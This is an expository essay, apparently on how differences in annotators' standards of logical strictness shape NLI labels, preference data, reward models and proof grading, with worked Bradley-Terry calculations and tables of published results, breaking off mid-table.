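That premise could be false. Suppose a company gives its partner a customer list so that the partner can price a joint bid, but the agreement never mentions the bid. Using the list for that purpose obeys the clause but violates the hypothesis. The premise is a fact about the contract, so knowing what the words mean does not establish it. Neutral is the correct formal label for the clause alone, though it might not be for the whole agreement.

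In the second example, the clause covers everything a party discloses, whatever the "way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". The hypothesis is that confidential information may include verbally conveyed information. Wang and colleagues call this neutral because, they say, the text does not support the assumption that speech is a form of disclosure.

It is hard to think of a case in which they would be right. Telling someone a secret discloses it, so a clause that covers every way of disclosing information covers speech. There is a gap only if the annotator ignores what "verbally" and "disclose" mean. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) distinguishes formal entailment, which has to hold whatever the non-logical words mean, from semantic entailment, which has to hold in every possible world once their meanings are fixed. The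 step from speech to disclosure is a semantic entailment but not a formal one, as is the step from "Tom is thin" to "Tom is not overweight".

A better reason for calling the second item neutral is that the clause does not identify the information it covers as "Confidential Information", a term that contracts usually define. But Wang and colleagues do not rely on this. When they rewrote the hypothesis to say that confidential information may include *recorded* information, they labelled it entailment, although it needs the same link to the defined term. The relevant difference seems to be that "recorded" appears in the clause and "verbally" does not.

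They also don't always require matching words. One of their entailments has "Recipient" in the premise and "Receiving Party" in the hypothesis, which a solver would treat as unrelated names unless someone specified that they mean the same thing. Kalouli and colleagues let annotators use word meanings even at the logical end of their scale, so boys count as kids. Two projects that both call their labels strictly logical would therefore probably label the clause on verbal disclosure differently.

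The written guidelines cause similar trouble. They tell annotators to rely only on the premise and ignore common business practice, but they also refer to "reasonable implications" and "reasonable assumptions" without saying which are reasonable. In one worked example, "The company may disclose confidential information to affiliates" does not entail "The company may disclose confidential information", because the second sentence drops the restriction. But a company that may disclose information to affiliates may disclose it to someone, so the label is right only if the annotator strengthens the hypothesis, as with "some but not all", to mean that the company may disclose the information to anyone.

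These examples do not show how many of the 71 entailments were lost because of a missing definition and how many because of a missing fact. The distinction matters to anyone using the labels because a missing fact needs to be looked up or asked about, while every competent reader may already know a missing definition.

### Giving the strict guidelines to models

Wang and colleagues also prompted five language models with the guidelines and asked them to label the items directly. They separately compared the models' reasoning with a solver's. Every model's most common error was labelling a neutral item as entailed. The paper reports errors as shares of all 610 items, about 48% of which are neutral, so the third column below converts them to shares of the neutral items.

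| Model | Neutral labelled as entailment, share of all items | Share of neutral items | Entailment labelled as neutral, share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1% | 25% | 9.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4% | 36% | 6.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3% | 42% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9% | 54% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4% | 63% | 4.2% |

Each model labelled between a quarter and nearly two-thirds of the neutral items as entailments. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models fill gaps with their own assumptions. This is plausible, since errors in the opposite direction were rarer for every model and much rarer for most. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also labelled neutral items as contradictions in 10.5% of all items, so its tendency to reach definite conclusions was not limited to entailment.

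Some of these errors are disputable. A model that said the clause on verbal disclosure covers speech would be marked wrong here, but most readers and many logicians would agree with it. A model could also defend a loose answer by citing the phrase "reasonable implications" in the guidelines. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-72B date from 2024, and models stronger than all five have since appeared, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

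### Asking one person for both standards

People can switch standards when asked, at least roughly. Kalouli and colleagues took 100 MNLI pairs from ChaosNLI on which the original five annotators had disagreed, and recruited 50 crowdworkers in the United States. Ten people labelled each pair twice, once as "a judge in court" and once as "a person on the street". The researchers excluded eight workers who failed a check.

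On 38 pairs, the majority chose neutral when answering as a judge and entailment when answering as a person on the street. The majority label was the same in both roles for 45 pairs. On the other 17, either at least one role produced a tie or the label changed from neutral as a judge to contradiction as a person on the street. Neutral did better in the judge's role on all 55 pairs where the results differed.

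The premise of one item is that most of the magazine *Slate* will not appear next week, the last of its usual summer weeks off. The hypothesis is that *Slate* won't be published much this summer. When ChaosNLI's 100 annotators each gave the item a single label, 62 chose entailment, 31 neutral and seven contradiction. The new workers chose neutral when labelling as judges and entailment when labelling as people on the street, which suggests that many of the 31 had applied a stricter standard than the 62.

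Workers asked for two labels side by side may have assumed that the labels should differ and exaggerated the contrast. Their labels also never changed as the experts' did in the example of the girl and the cupcake, where the experts used logic to accept a conclusion that common sense left open. Crowdworkers probably take thinking like a judge to mean demanding more proof, so the instruction raises the threshold t without teaching them the rules of formal logic.

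The share of labels that changed varied widely between these collections:

| Items | How the items were chosen | Pairs with different labels |
|---|---|---|
| SICK, all 9,927 | The whole collection | 3% |
| SICK, 3,138 labelled by hand | The programs and the crowd had not clearly agreed | 10% |
| ContractNLI, 400 or 500 | Part of a collection of real contracts | 27% or 22% |
| MNLI, 100 | Five annotators had disagreed | 55% |

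Much of this variation comes from how the items were chosen. SICK uses captions with difficult language removed, and the MNLI pairs were disputed from the start. The contract figure also compares labels from different people, who may not have seen the same amount of text. A developer can't infer from these percentages how many labels in a new dataset depend on the standard, but could estimate the number by relabelling a small random sample.

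Kalouli and colleagues estimate that asking for both stances takes one and a half times as long as asking for one label. For pairs like the 254 straightforward ones in their trial set, the second label would be identical to the first, despite the extra time. *Entailed Between the Lines* describes a quicker arrangement, in which implied entailments have their own label. In that 2025 dataset, the majority view of expert annotators matched the assigned label for 94% of implied entailments and 96% of explicit ones.

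## How do differences in strictness enter a reward model?

Strict annotators who compare the two answers about Ana and the laptop policy will mostly choose the careful one, which says the policy doesn't settle the question. Plain readers will mostly choose the direct one, which says she may not take a laptop home. A standard reward model learns from both groups' labels but gives each answer only one score.

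The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models with this method alone, and the best one beat every earlier open reward model on all seven benchmarks they tried.

### What the formula learns from a mixed pool

Let r_c be the score of the careful answer and r_d the score of the direct one. The formula gives the probability that an annotator prefers the careful answer:

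P(careful preferred) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ = r_c − r_d

The probability that the careful answer wins depends only on the gap Δ. It is 50% when Δ is 0 and 90% when Δ is 2.2.

Training looks for the scores that make the collected labels most probable. If a share p of the labels favours the careful answer, that means minimising

L(Δ) = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(Δ)).

The slope of this loss is σ(Δ) − p, so the minimum lies where σ(Δ) = p. Solving for the gap gives

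Δ = log(p / (1 − p)).

With plenty of labels, then, the gap is the logarithm of the odds that a label favours the careful answer.

Now take some invented rates. Strict annotators prefer the careful answer 90% of the time and plain readers 20% of the time. If a share s of the annotators is strict,

p = 0.9s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.7s.

With 30% strict annotators, 41% of the labels favour the careful answer and the gap is log(0.41 / 0.59) = −0.36, so the direct answer gets the higher score. With 50% strict annotators, 55% of the labels favour the careful answer and the gap is +0.20, so the careful answer gets the higher score. The sign flips when the share of strict annotators, s, is 3/7, or about 43%. A developer can therefore change which answer scores higher by recruiting different annotators, even if no annotator changes their mind.

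The pooled gap also differs from the weighted average of the gaps that each group's labels would produce separately. Strict labels alone would produce a gap of +2.20, and plain labels alone −1.39. With 40% strict annotators, the weighted average is +0.05, but the model trained on the pooled labels learns a gap of −0.08. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain more generally, in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that two populations can produce the same vote shares even though their average rewards differ, so the votes alone can't determine which answer has the higher average.

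Many developers don't train on every label. They take a majority vote on each pair first, which makes the gap wider. If three annotators come from the pool with 30% strict members, the chance that at least two favour the careful answer is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.37,

and the gap grows from −0.36 to −0.55. Larger panels would widen it further, since a big enough panel would almost always side with the 59%.

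### How optimisation magnifies a small gap

A gap of −0.36 looks harmless, but developers then train a language model to score well. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new answer probabilities:

maximise (average reward) − w × (KL divergence from the original model).

For a given question, the best possible solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/w) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The odds of the careful answer therefore change as follows:

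new odds = old odds × e^(Δ/w) = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/w)

If w is 1 and the original model gave both answers equally often, the trained model gives the careful answer 41% of the time, which matches the annotators' split. If w is 0.1, training raises the annotators' odds to the tenth power, which multiplies the original model's odds of giving the careful answer by e^(−3.64), or 0.026. A model that originally gave both answers equally often then gives the direct answer 97.4% of the time. Even a model that originally gave the careful answer 90% of the time would give it only 19% of the time after training.

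The table shows the same calculation for other pools. The last column assumes an even starting point, a weight of 0.1 and training on every label.

| Strict annotators | Labels for the careful answer | Gap, every label | Gap, majority of three | Careful answer after optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | −1.39 | −2.15 | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 41% | −0.36 | −0.55 | 2.6% |
| 40% | 48% | −0.08 | −0.12 | 31% |
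| 50% | 55% | +0.20 | +0.30 | 88% |
| 100% | 90% | +2.20 | +3.55 | over 99.9% |

As the share of strict annotators rises from 40% to 50%, the careful answer goes from a minority of the model's outputs to nearly all of them. Real training only approximates this optimum, so the percentages indicate the direction and rough size of the effect. The same pooling occurs when people mark single steps of a solution as right or wrong to train a process reward model.

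### Hidden context and a third answer

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't part of the reward model's input. Their examples include an annotator's income and data "labeled according to different criteria", so an unstated standard of inference fits the definition.

Bradley-Terry training provably combines hidden contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other candidate answers, and the reward model ranks answers in that order. *Differential Voting* (2026) points out that for a single pair the method follows the majority, so the Borda count makes a difference only when there are more than two candidates.

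Suppose a third, hedged answer about Ana is "probably not, though the policy doesn't strictly say so". Suppose also that 55% of annotators are plain readers, who rank the answers direct, hedged, careful, and 45% are strict readers, who rank them hedged, careful, direct. For simplicity, assume everyone always votes according to their ranking.

| | Against direct | Against hedged | Against careful | Borda count |
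|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
| Hedged | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 |
| Careful | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 |

The hedged answer scores highest, although a majority prefers the direct answer to it. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers, and here that produces a reasonable compromise between the two standards. Nash learning from human feedback, which uses the pairwise votes without first reducing them to scores, would choose the direct answer if nothing kept it close to the original model.

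However, the compromise is sensitive to duplicate answers. With 30% strict annotators, the direct answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65. If the developer then adds a paraphrase of the careful answer to the candidates, the hedged answer beats both versions every time. Its count rises to 0.77, which puts it back in front even though no annotator has changed their view. Language models produce many near-identical answers, so Halpern and colleagues consider this a practical concern.

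Annotators can also exploit the rule. If the 55% who favour the direct answer falsely ranked the hedged answer last, the hedged answer's count would fall to 0.45 and the direct answer would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested their method on preference data from the AI company Anthropic. In one part of the data, annotators chose the more helpful and honest answer. In the other, they chose the answer that did not go along with a harmful request. The combined labels don't show which instruction an annotator was following. The researchers trained a reward model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer, an approach they call distributional preference learning. The range was wide where the two instructions conflicted. When they penalized answers with a wide range, the reward model preferred far fewer answers in which a user had tricked the chatbot into helping with something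 harmful. This is evidence that the method can work, but the two instructions differed much more obviously than two standards of inference do, so it doesn't show that the method would detect differences in strictness.

### Disputed pairs in real preference data

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often annotators disagree in two datasets used to train reward models. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. The paper counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Annotators strongly preferred opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2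 pairs.

They then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. The most common was length, which was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Others included unclear prompts, formatting, refusals and factual errors. None of the ten categories is about how strictly an annotator judges whether a conclusion follows.

Strictness may still have had an effect, because a dispute about Ana would have to go into one of the existing categories. A strict annotator might call the direct answer an error, since the policy doesn't support it. A plain reader might call the careful answer long and uninformative. Someone else might decide that the question was unclear. Zhang and colleagues looked for reasons in the prompts and answers, where a person's standard is hard to see without other labels by the same person. Any estimate of how much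 strictness contributes to these disagreements is therefore an inference.

Annotators may also follow different standards while believing they follow the same instruction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people who share the same values can still disagree about what a word such as "helpful" means. A plain reader and a strict one could sincerely pick different answers about Ana as the more helpful one.

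Some indirect evidence suggests that reward models favour the direct answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that every reward model tested scored plainly stated wrong answers higher than wrong answers that expressed uncertainty. When the correct answer expressed uncertainty, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A pool of mostly plain readers would have this effect, but so would annotators who enjoy confident prose. The careful answer also expresses a somewhat different kind of uncertainty, since it states firmly that the policy leaves the question open.

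### Why training on every label may not be enough

According to the formula, a model trained on every label should give a smaller gap to pairs that divide people. Zhang and colleagues found that this mostly didn't happen. They trained one of their reward models to predict the annotators' combined scores in HelpSteer2. Its average gap was 1.57 on pairs where annotators agreed on the winner and 0.86 on pairs they agreed were tied. The gap was 1.22 on diverging pairs and 1.34 on those with strong preferences on both sides, which is closer to the gap for agreed winners than to the gap for ties.

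Keeping every label instead of a majority label narrowed the gaps on pairs with an agreed winner as well as on agreed ties. For the Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref, the average predicted chance that the answer it scored higher would win fell from 79% to 67% on pairs with an agreed winner, and from 66% to 58% on agreed ties. The derivation assumes that the model can adjust the score of every answer freely. But a real model uses the same parameters for all answers, so it can match a split vote only if it has learned to recognise the kind of pair that splits people. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that sharing parameters can even make some simple reward models rank two answers in the opposite order to the one that every annotator chose.

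Zhang and colleagues had more success with reward models that predict a distribution of scores. The table shows how often each model picked the answer that annotators preferred, and how well it detected disputed pairs, where some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. The detection score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen disputed pair as more disputed than a randomly chosen pair that annotators agreed on, so guessing gives 0.5.

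| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, method of Siththaranjan and colleagues | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, method of Zhang and colleagues | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
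| Probability of each score from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The ordinary models did slightly worse than guessing. The best distributional models did better and lost little accuracy, but 0.648 is still far from reliable. A developer could use such a model to choose which pairs to review again, but not to find out why people disagreed about them.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, explain part of the difficulty. Suppose each answer's score follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. The chance that answer A beats answer B is then

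Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves this chance unchanged, so comparisons alone can't show how large the spread really is. Fang and colleagues fix the scale by adding two labels to individual answers, one for whether the answer clears a low bar for quality and one for whether it clears a high bar.

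In one test on MultiPref, adding these labels to a model that predicts a mean and a spread raised its accuracy on RewardBench, a common benchmark for reward models, from 73.2% to 80.4%. On a second benchmark, based on human preferences, accuracy rose only from 57.7% to 58.2%, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model did slightly better, with 59.3%. The extra labels came from other AI models, so if those models accepted the direct answer about Ana, their standard for what follows from a policy would carry over to the new reward model too.

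### When disagreement barely changes the labels

Annotators can disagree about whether a text supports an answer and still produce much the same preferences. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) had four AI models answer 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each model answered every question six times, with a different set of retrieved passages each time. Four other AI models judged whether the passages fully supported, partly supported, did not support or contradicted each answer. These judges agreed 84.3% of the time, but kappa was only 0.379, partly because 86% of the answers were labelled fully supported, which made chance agreement high.

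Franzone and colleagues turned the judgements into preference pairs by a fixed rule. When the relevant passage was present, they ranked an attempt to answer above a refusal and compared two attempts on support, then correctness, then completeness. When they had removed it, they ranked a refusal above an attempt. They built 1,220 pairs from one judge's labels and then rebuilt them from the other judges' labels. The preference stayed the same in 91.7% of the pairs and reversed in 15 (1.2%).

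This is good evidence that a low kappa needn't mean a reward model learns the opposite preference. But 957 of the 1,220 pairs compared an attempt with a refusal, and the judges almost never disagreed about which was which (kappa 0.998). Only 169 pairs depended on how well the passages supported the answers. Franzone and colleagues report that 99.8% of the pairs decided by attempt or refusal kept their direction. By subtraction, only about 164 of the other 263 pairs (62%) kept theirs. At most 15 of those 263 can have reversed, so most of the pairs that didn't keep their direction must have lost their clear preference. Disagreement about support therefore seems to have weakened or removed preferences much more often than it reversed them.

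The judges were all AI models with the same written instructions, so they may have shared a standard that a mixed group of people would not. The researchers also knew which passages they had removed, so the rule settled in advance whether refusing was right, which is the question that divides people about Ana. The judges only had to say whether an answer was a refusal.

A rule like this can greatly change a scorer's behaviour. Franzone and colleagues also used ContextualJudgeBench, a general benchmark that includes pairs where the passages don't contain the answer and the right choice is to refuse. An existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-8B, scored the refusal higher in only 2% of these pairs. Ministral-8B, a language model used as a scorer, went from 30% to 78% after training on pairs that followed explicit rules about support and refusal.

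### Noise or a stable difference

Some disagreement arises because the same person would answer differently on another day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared chatbot answers that used personal information about them with answers that did not. Ten people came back after three days and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%), including 73.9% of those where their original preference was strong and 58.6% of those where it was slight.

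These questions were about personal taste and the sample was only ten people, so the rate could be quite different for judgements about what follows from a text. Still, if one annotator can disagree with themselves this often, disagreement between two annotators doesn't necessarily mean that they hold different standards.

Repeat judgements can help to show whether a reward gap comes from a strict minority or from wavering by everyone. A pool in which every annotator chooses the careful answer 41% of the time produces the same reward gap as the pool with 30% strict annotators. In both pools, two randomly chosen annotators agree 52% of the time. But if people's repeated choices are independent, annotators in the wavering pool also agree with themselves only 52% of the time, while those in the mixed pool do so 72% of the time. Halpern and colleagues note that one comparison per annotator can't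 distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly split one.

Careless reading is another possible cause. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 preference pairs and recorded which words annotators uncovered with the mouse. Annotators who reread an answer tended to agree with others more, and those with long reading times agreed less. Annotators were especially likely to skip the later parts of answers. If the careful answer about Ana put its explanation at the end, some people might reject it without reading the explanation.

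### More than one acceptable answer

A forced choice can also create a winner where annotators would have accepted both answers. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge whether each of three AI answers to a question was acceptable, without having to pick one. Three people judged the answers to each of 107 questions, many of them about religion, language or working life. On 85 questions (79%), at least two people accepted at least two of the answers.

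Keeping only the most accepted answer hid much of this support. The answer in the third position was the sole winner on only 14 questions but had majority support on 73. On 44 questions, answers tied for the most acceptances, so the one kept depended on how the researchers broke the tie. If an answer needed acceptance from all three people, only 23 questions had more than one accepted answer.

Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model. A reward model can give two answers similarly high scores, but differences in strictness are lost when a developer keeps only the majority label, or when optimisation turns a small difference in scores into a large difference in behaviour. Whether the majority's answer should win is a separate question about fairness.

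Accepting both answers about Ana is also harder than accepting two pieces of practical advice, because the direct answer and the careful one can't both be right under a single meaning of "follows". An annotator might accept each under a different standard, but ticking both would not record the difference in standards.

### How to isolate strictness

A controlled experiment could measure the effect that the preference datasets leave to inference. Researchers would write short policies in the style of Ana's, each with a direct and a careful answer of similar length, tone and format. They would then change the policy while keeping the answers the same:

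| Policy | Direct answer: Ana may not | Careful answer: the policy doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who have signed may take a laptop home | Depends on the standard | Depends on the standard |
| Only employees who have signed may take a laptop home | Right on any standard | Wrong on any standard |
| Employees who have signed may take a laptop home, and some others may too | Wrong on any standard | Right on any standard |

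Strictness should affect the choice mainly in the first row. Someone who chooses the careful answer even when the policy says "only" probably likes cautious wording or hasn't read closely. Someone who chooses the direct answer in the last case may like definite answers or have missed the end of the sentence.

The researchers could randomly assign annotators to three groups, which would make the groups similar in their taste for length and tone. Written instructions would tell one group to choose the answer that claims only what the policy guarantees, and another to choose as an ordinary attentive reader would. The third group should get no instruction, because people may exaggerate a standard when told to apply it, as some of the crowdworkers who labelled "as a judge" perhaps did. A separate set of inference questions could show which standard its members already hold.

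Each annotator would need to judge many pairs, repeat some of them a few days later, and have the option to say they are unsure. Ranking three answers at a time would also help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying the hidden types of annotator in a pool requires rankings of at least three answers. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each person can be enough under certain assumptions, so the researchers should also record who gave each label.

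They would then train reward models on the same pairs and the same number of labels, varying only the strict group's share of the labels, and test the models on policies about new subjects. If strictness enters as the formula predicts, the gap on ambiguous policies should rise with the strict share and change sign near the mix implied by the two groups' measured rates, while the order of the answers on the control policies stays the same. If the careful answer's relative score also rose where the policy says "only", the reward model would have learned to favour cautious wording whether or not the policy called for it.

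## What standard do people apply to proofs and reasoning steps?

People who grade mathematical reasoning need more than the formal reading, even though explicit premises and exact definitions seem to make mathematics the easiest subject to label that way. If they checked only whether the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, a one-line proof that says "this follows from the axioms" would be faultless for any provable theorem. Graders also want to see why the conclusion follows, and how much the writer has to show depends on who is reading.

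The best-known set of labels for single steps is PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps in a language model's solutions to competition maths problems, and trained a process reward model on the labels. Under the labelling instructions, a step passes if it is appropriate in context, reasonable and correct, and contains only computations that a reader can easily verify. A passing step is "positive" if it also moves the solution forward and "neutral" if it doesn't. Every other step is "negative".

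"Neutral" therefore means something different in PRM800K than in NLI, because a neutral step in PRM800K is correct. Lightman and colleagues also describe the label in two ways. In the main text, it marks ambiguity, and annotators may use it for a poor suggestion that is technically valid. Under the instructions in the appendix, an annotator could mark a poor suggestion negative because it isn't "appropriate in context".

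### Easy for whom?

Suppose a solution contains this line:

> The remainder when 2^100 is divided by 101 is 1.

A number theorist accepts at once that 2^100 leaves remainder 1 on division by 101, because 101 is prime and Fermat's little theorem says that 2^(p − 1) leaves remainder 1 on division by p for every odd prime p. A student who has never met the theorem must divide a 31-digit number or work around it in several lines. If the number theorist passes the step and the student marks it negative, both have followed the instructions, but the student would have given a false step the same label.

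This differs from the disagreement about Ana because the premise missing from the laptop policy might be false, whereas Fermat's little theorem is true. The student would accept the line after seeing the theorem. The two readers disagree only about how much work a writer may leave to the reader, which is most of what strictness means in a proof.

OpenAI reduced this variation by screening its annotators. Each had to label 30 test questions on which researchers had marked the steps that someone could reasonably call incorrect, and had to match the researchers at least 75% of the time. OpenAI kept testing the annotators it admitted and removed those whose work got worse. This probably made the labels more consistent, but it also made the researchers' idea of "easily" the standard for everyone else.

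### Three meanings of a correct step

Checking steps by hand is expensive, so developers have looked for cheaper tests, and these change what "correct" means. One PRM800K problem asks for the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. If the numerator is x, then 5x = 2(3x − 7), so 5x = 6x − 14 and x = 14.

A step might count as correct because it follows from the earlier ones. It might instead count as correct because the solution is still recoverable, meaning that someone could carry on to the right answer without undoing the step. Or a developer might have a language model continue the solution several times from that step and count how often it reaches the right answer. Researchers call this Monte Carlo estimation. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, give two versions of it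 for K continuations:

- Soft estimate: the share of the K continuations that reach the right answer.
- Hard estimate: 1 if at least one of them does, and 0 otherwise.

The table shows the results of the three tests on some invented steps, with the hard estimate in the last column. The third step comes from a different problem, which asks for 16/64 + 1/2.

| Step | Follows from earlier steps | Recoverable without undoing it | Passes the sampling test |
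|---|---|---|---|
| 5x = 2(3x − 7), so 5x = 6x − 14 | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |
| 5x = 2(3x − 7), so 5x = 6x − 7 | No | No | If any continuation corrects the slip |
| Cancel the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | No, although the result is true | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Square both sides: 25x² = 4(3x − 7)² | Yes | Yes | Only if some continuation rejects the false solution x = 14/11 |

The slip in the second row can easily pass. If the model corrects it in only 20% of continuations, at least one of eight succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8^8, or 83%. Valid steps are also often rejected on hard problems. If the model finishes correctly only 5% of the time after a valid step, all eight continuations fail with probability 0.95^8, or 66%, and the step counts as wrong. Sampling more continuations would accept more of the valid steps, but also more of the invalid ones.

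Xie and colleagues compared hard estimates with the human labels in PRM800K, using seven different models to write the continuations. The labels matched on 61% to 67% of steps, and larger models were not reliably better. They then had another model look for continuations that succeeded only by correcting the step, and counted those as failures. This raised agreement to between 67% and 71%. The filter can't catch the cancelled 6s, because nothing later in the solution needs correcting.

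Xie and colleagues argue that a step's correctness is a property of the reasoning and shouldn't depend on which model continues it. That is true of validity, but the human labels they use as the reference also depend partly on the reader, since a correct computation that is hard to check counts as negative. Some of the remaining disagreement may therefore not come from errors in the sampling method.

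A less generous rule comes from Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*. When they sampled 1,000 steps from PRM800K, some that people had marked wrong still had continuations that reached the right answer. They decided to accept a step only if

(estimated chance of success after the step) / (estimated chance of success at the start) > 0.5.

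Experts settled on a threshold of 0.5 after checking random samples. Like the threshold t for ordinary text, it is a choice about how lenient to be. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, an invalid step that cuts the chance of success to 50% still passes, because 0.5 / 0.9 is 0.56, which is above 0.5.

### Labels after the first mistake

Suppose the solution goes wrong at 5x = 6x − 7 and the next line is "so x = 7". That line follows from the one before it but is false for the original problem. Whether an annotator accepts it would depend on whether they are checking the algebra or the answer.

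Asking whether the line follows from everything above it doesn't help. The earlier lines imply 5x = 6x − 14, which together with 5x = 6x − 7 gives 14 = 7. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so every later line would count as following, as with the contradictory text about Oswego.

Developers mostly avoid having to judge the steps that come after an error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) defines its labels by the position of the first error, because the correctness of later steps may be ambiguous. Sun and colleagues describe a convention of marking every later step incorrect. That convention would mark even a good correction, such as "wait, 2 × 7 is 14, so x = 14", as a mistake.

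Lightman and colleagues stopped at the first error for other reasons, to keep labelling costs down and to make a fairer comparison with reward models trained only on whether the final answer was right. In the main phase of the project, the task ended as soon as an annotator marked a step negative. The student who rejects the line about 2^100 would therefore leave the rest of the solution unlabelled, while the specialist, who is less strict about that line, would label all of it.

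### What graders forgive in a full proof

People who grade whole proofs must decide how to treat steps the writer left out. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains verdicts on 5,062 proofs written by language models, mostly for school-level olympiad problems. The 13 judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect, and under their guidelines a proof was correct if it would earn at least 5 points out of 7.

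| Small flaws, worth about a point each | Flaws that make a proof incorrect |
|---|---|
| A small calculation mistake that is easy to fix | Leaving out heavy algebra, even with the method outlined |
| A missed special case that is easy to settle | Generalising from a pattern without proving it |
| A skipped step that takes little reasoning or work | Calling a step trivial when the reason isn't immediately obvious |
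| | Citing an obscure theorem that a quick search doesn't find |

Dekoninck and colleagues wrote these rules partly to stop judges from being too strict. The rules are looser than the formal reading because a proof with a false line can still be "correct", but they are also stricter because a proof can fail for leaving out routine algebra, even if every line is true and follows from the ones before.

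In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) used the full scale from 0 to 7, with a separate marking scheme for each of 145 competition problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from reference solutions, although the paper refers to them at one point as human. Experts helped choose and refine the method, and judged about 85% of the final schemes to be reasonable and high-quality. The graders used the schemes as a guide, not a checklist, so a valid but unexpected proof could earn full marks.

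One scheme, for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, shows how small a gap can be. Part of the reference solution reaches two equations about the roots of a polynomial:

r₁b + c = 0 and r₂b + c = 0.

Subtracting the two equations gives (r₁ − r₂)b = 0, so b is 0 if r₁ and r₂ are different. A writer who doesn't use the fact that they differ loses one point under the scheme. The problem says that the polynomial has no repeated roots, so a reader can fill the gap in seconds. If the problem had allowed repeated roots, the same line would be an error, because b could then be any number.

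The scheme gives a proof with a flawed lemma (a supporting result) at most 5 points. Taken literally, that score is high enough to count as correct in the Open Proof Corpus, although the corpus's judges would probably treat a flawed lemma as more than a small mistake.

### When does a gap become an error?

Mathematicians leave gaps in proofs because they write them for people to read. Spelling out every routine step would make most proofs far longer and can hide the key idea. The graders in Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026), *GTBench*, found it hard to pick out the main argument in one model's answers, which averaged nearly 4,000 words. Those answers were also often wrong, so this is only weak evidence for brevity. Software that checks proofs line by line doesn't have this problem, but it needs every inference in a form it can verify.

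The grading rules suggest that a gap is acceptable when the intended reader could fill it with routine work, using what the proof has already established. It becomes an error when the unproved claim is false. In one proof that Ma and colleagues studied, DeepSeek-R1 asserted that an expression is never negative. Counterexamples exist, so adding detail could not have fixed the argument. A true claim can also be too much to leave unproved if proving it is most of the problem.

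The standard also depends on who wrote the proof. The models in the Open Proof Corpus were told not to skip steps, so the judges had to assume that a model which called a step trivial didn't know how to derive it. A mathematician reading a trusted colleague's paper would probably assume the opposite. The same missing line in the same proof can therefore count as a harmless gap or as a failure. The judges' assumption is reasonable if the label is meant to record what a model can prove, but someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true might prefer the mathematician's standard.

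### How well do graders agree?

Three projects measured agreement in different ways:

| Dataset | Graders | Verdict | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
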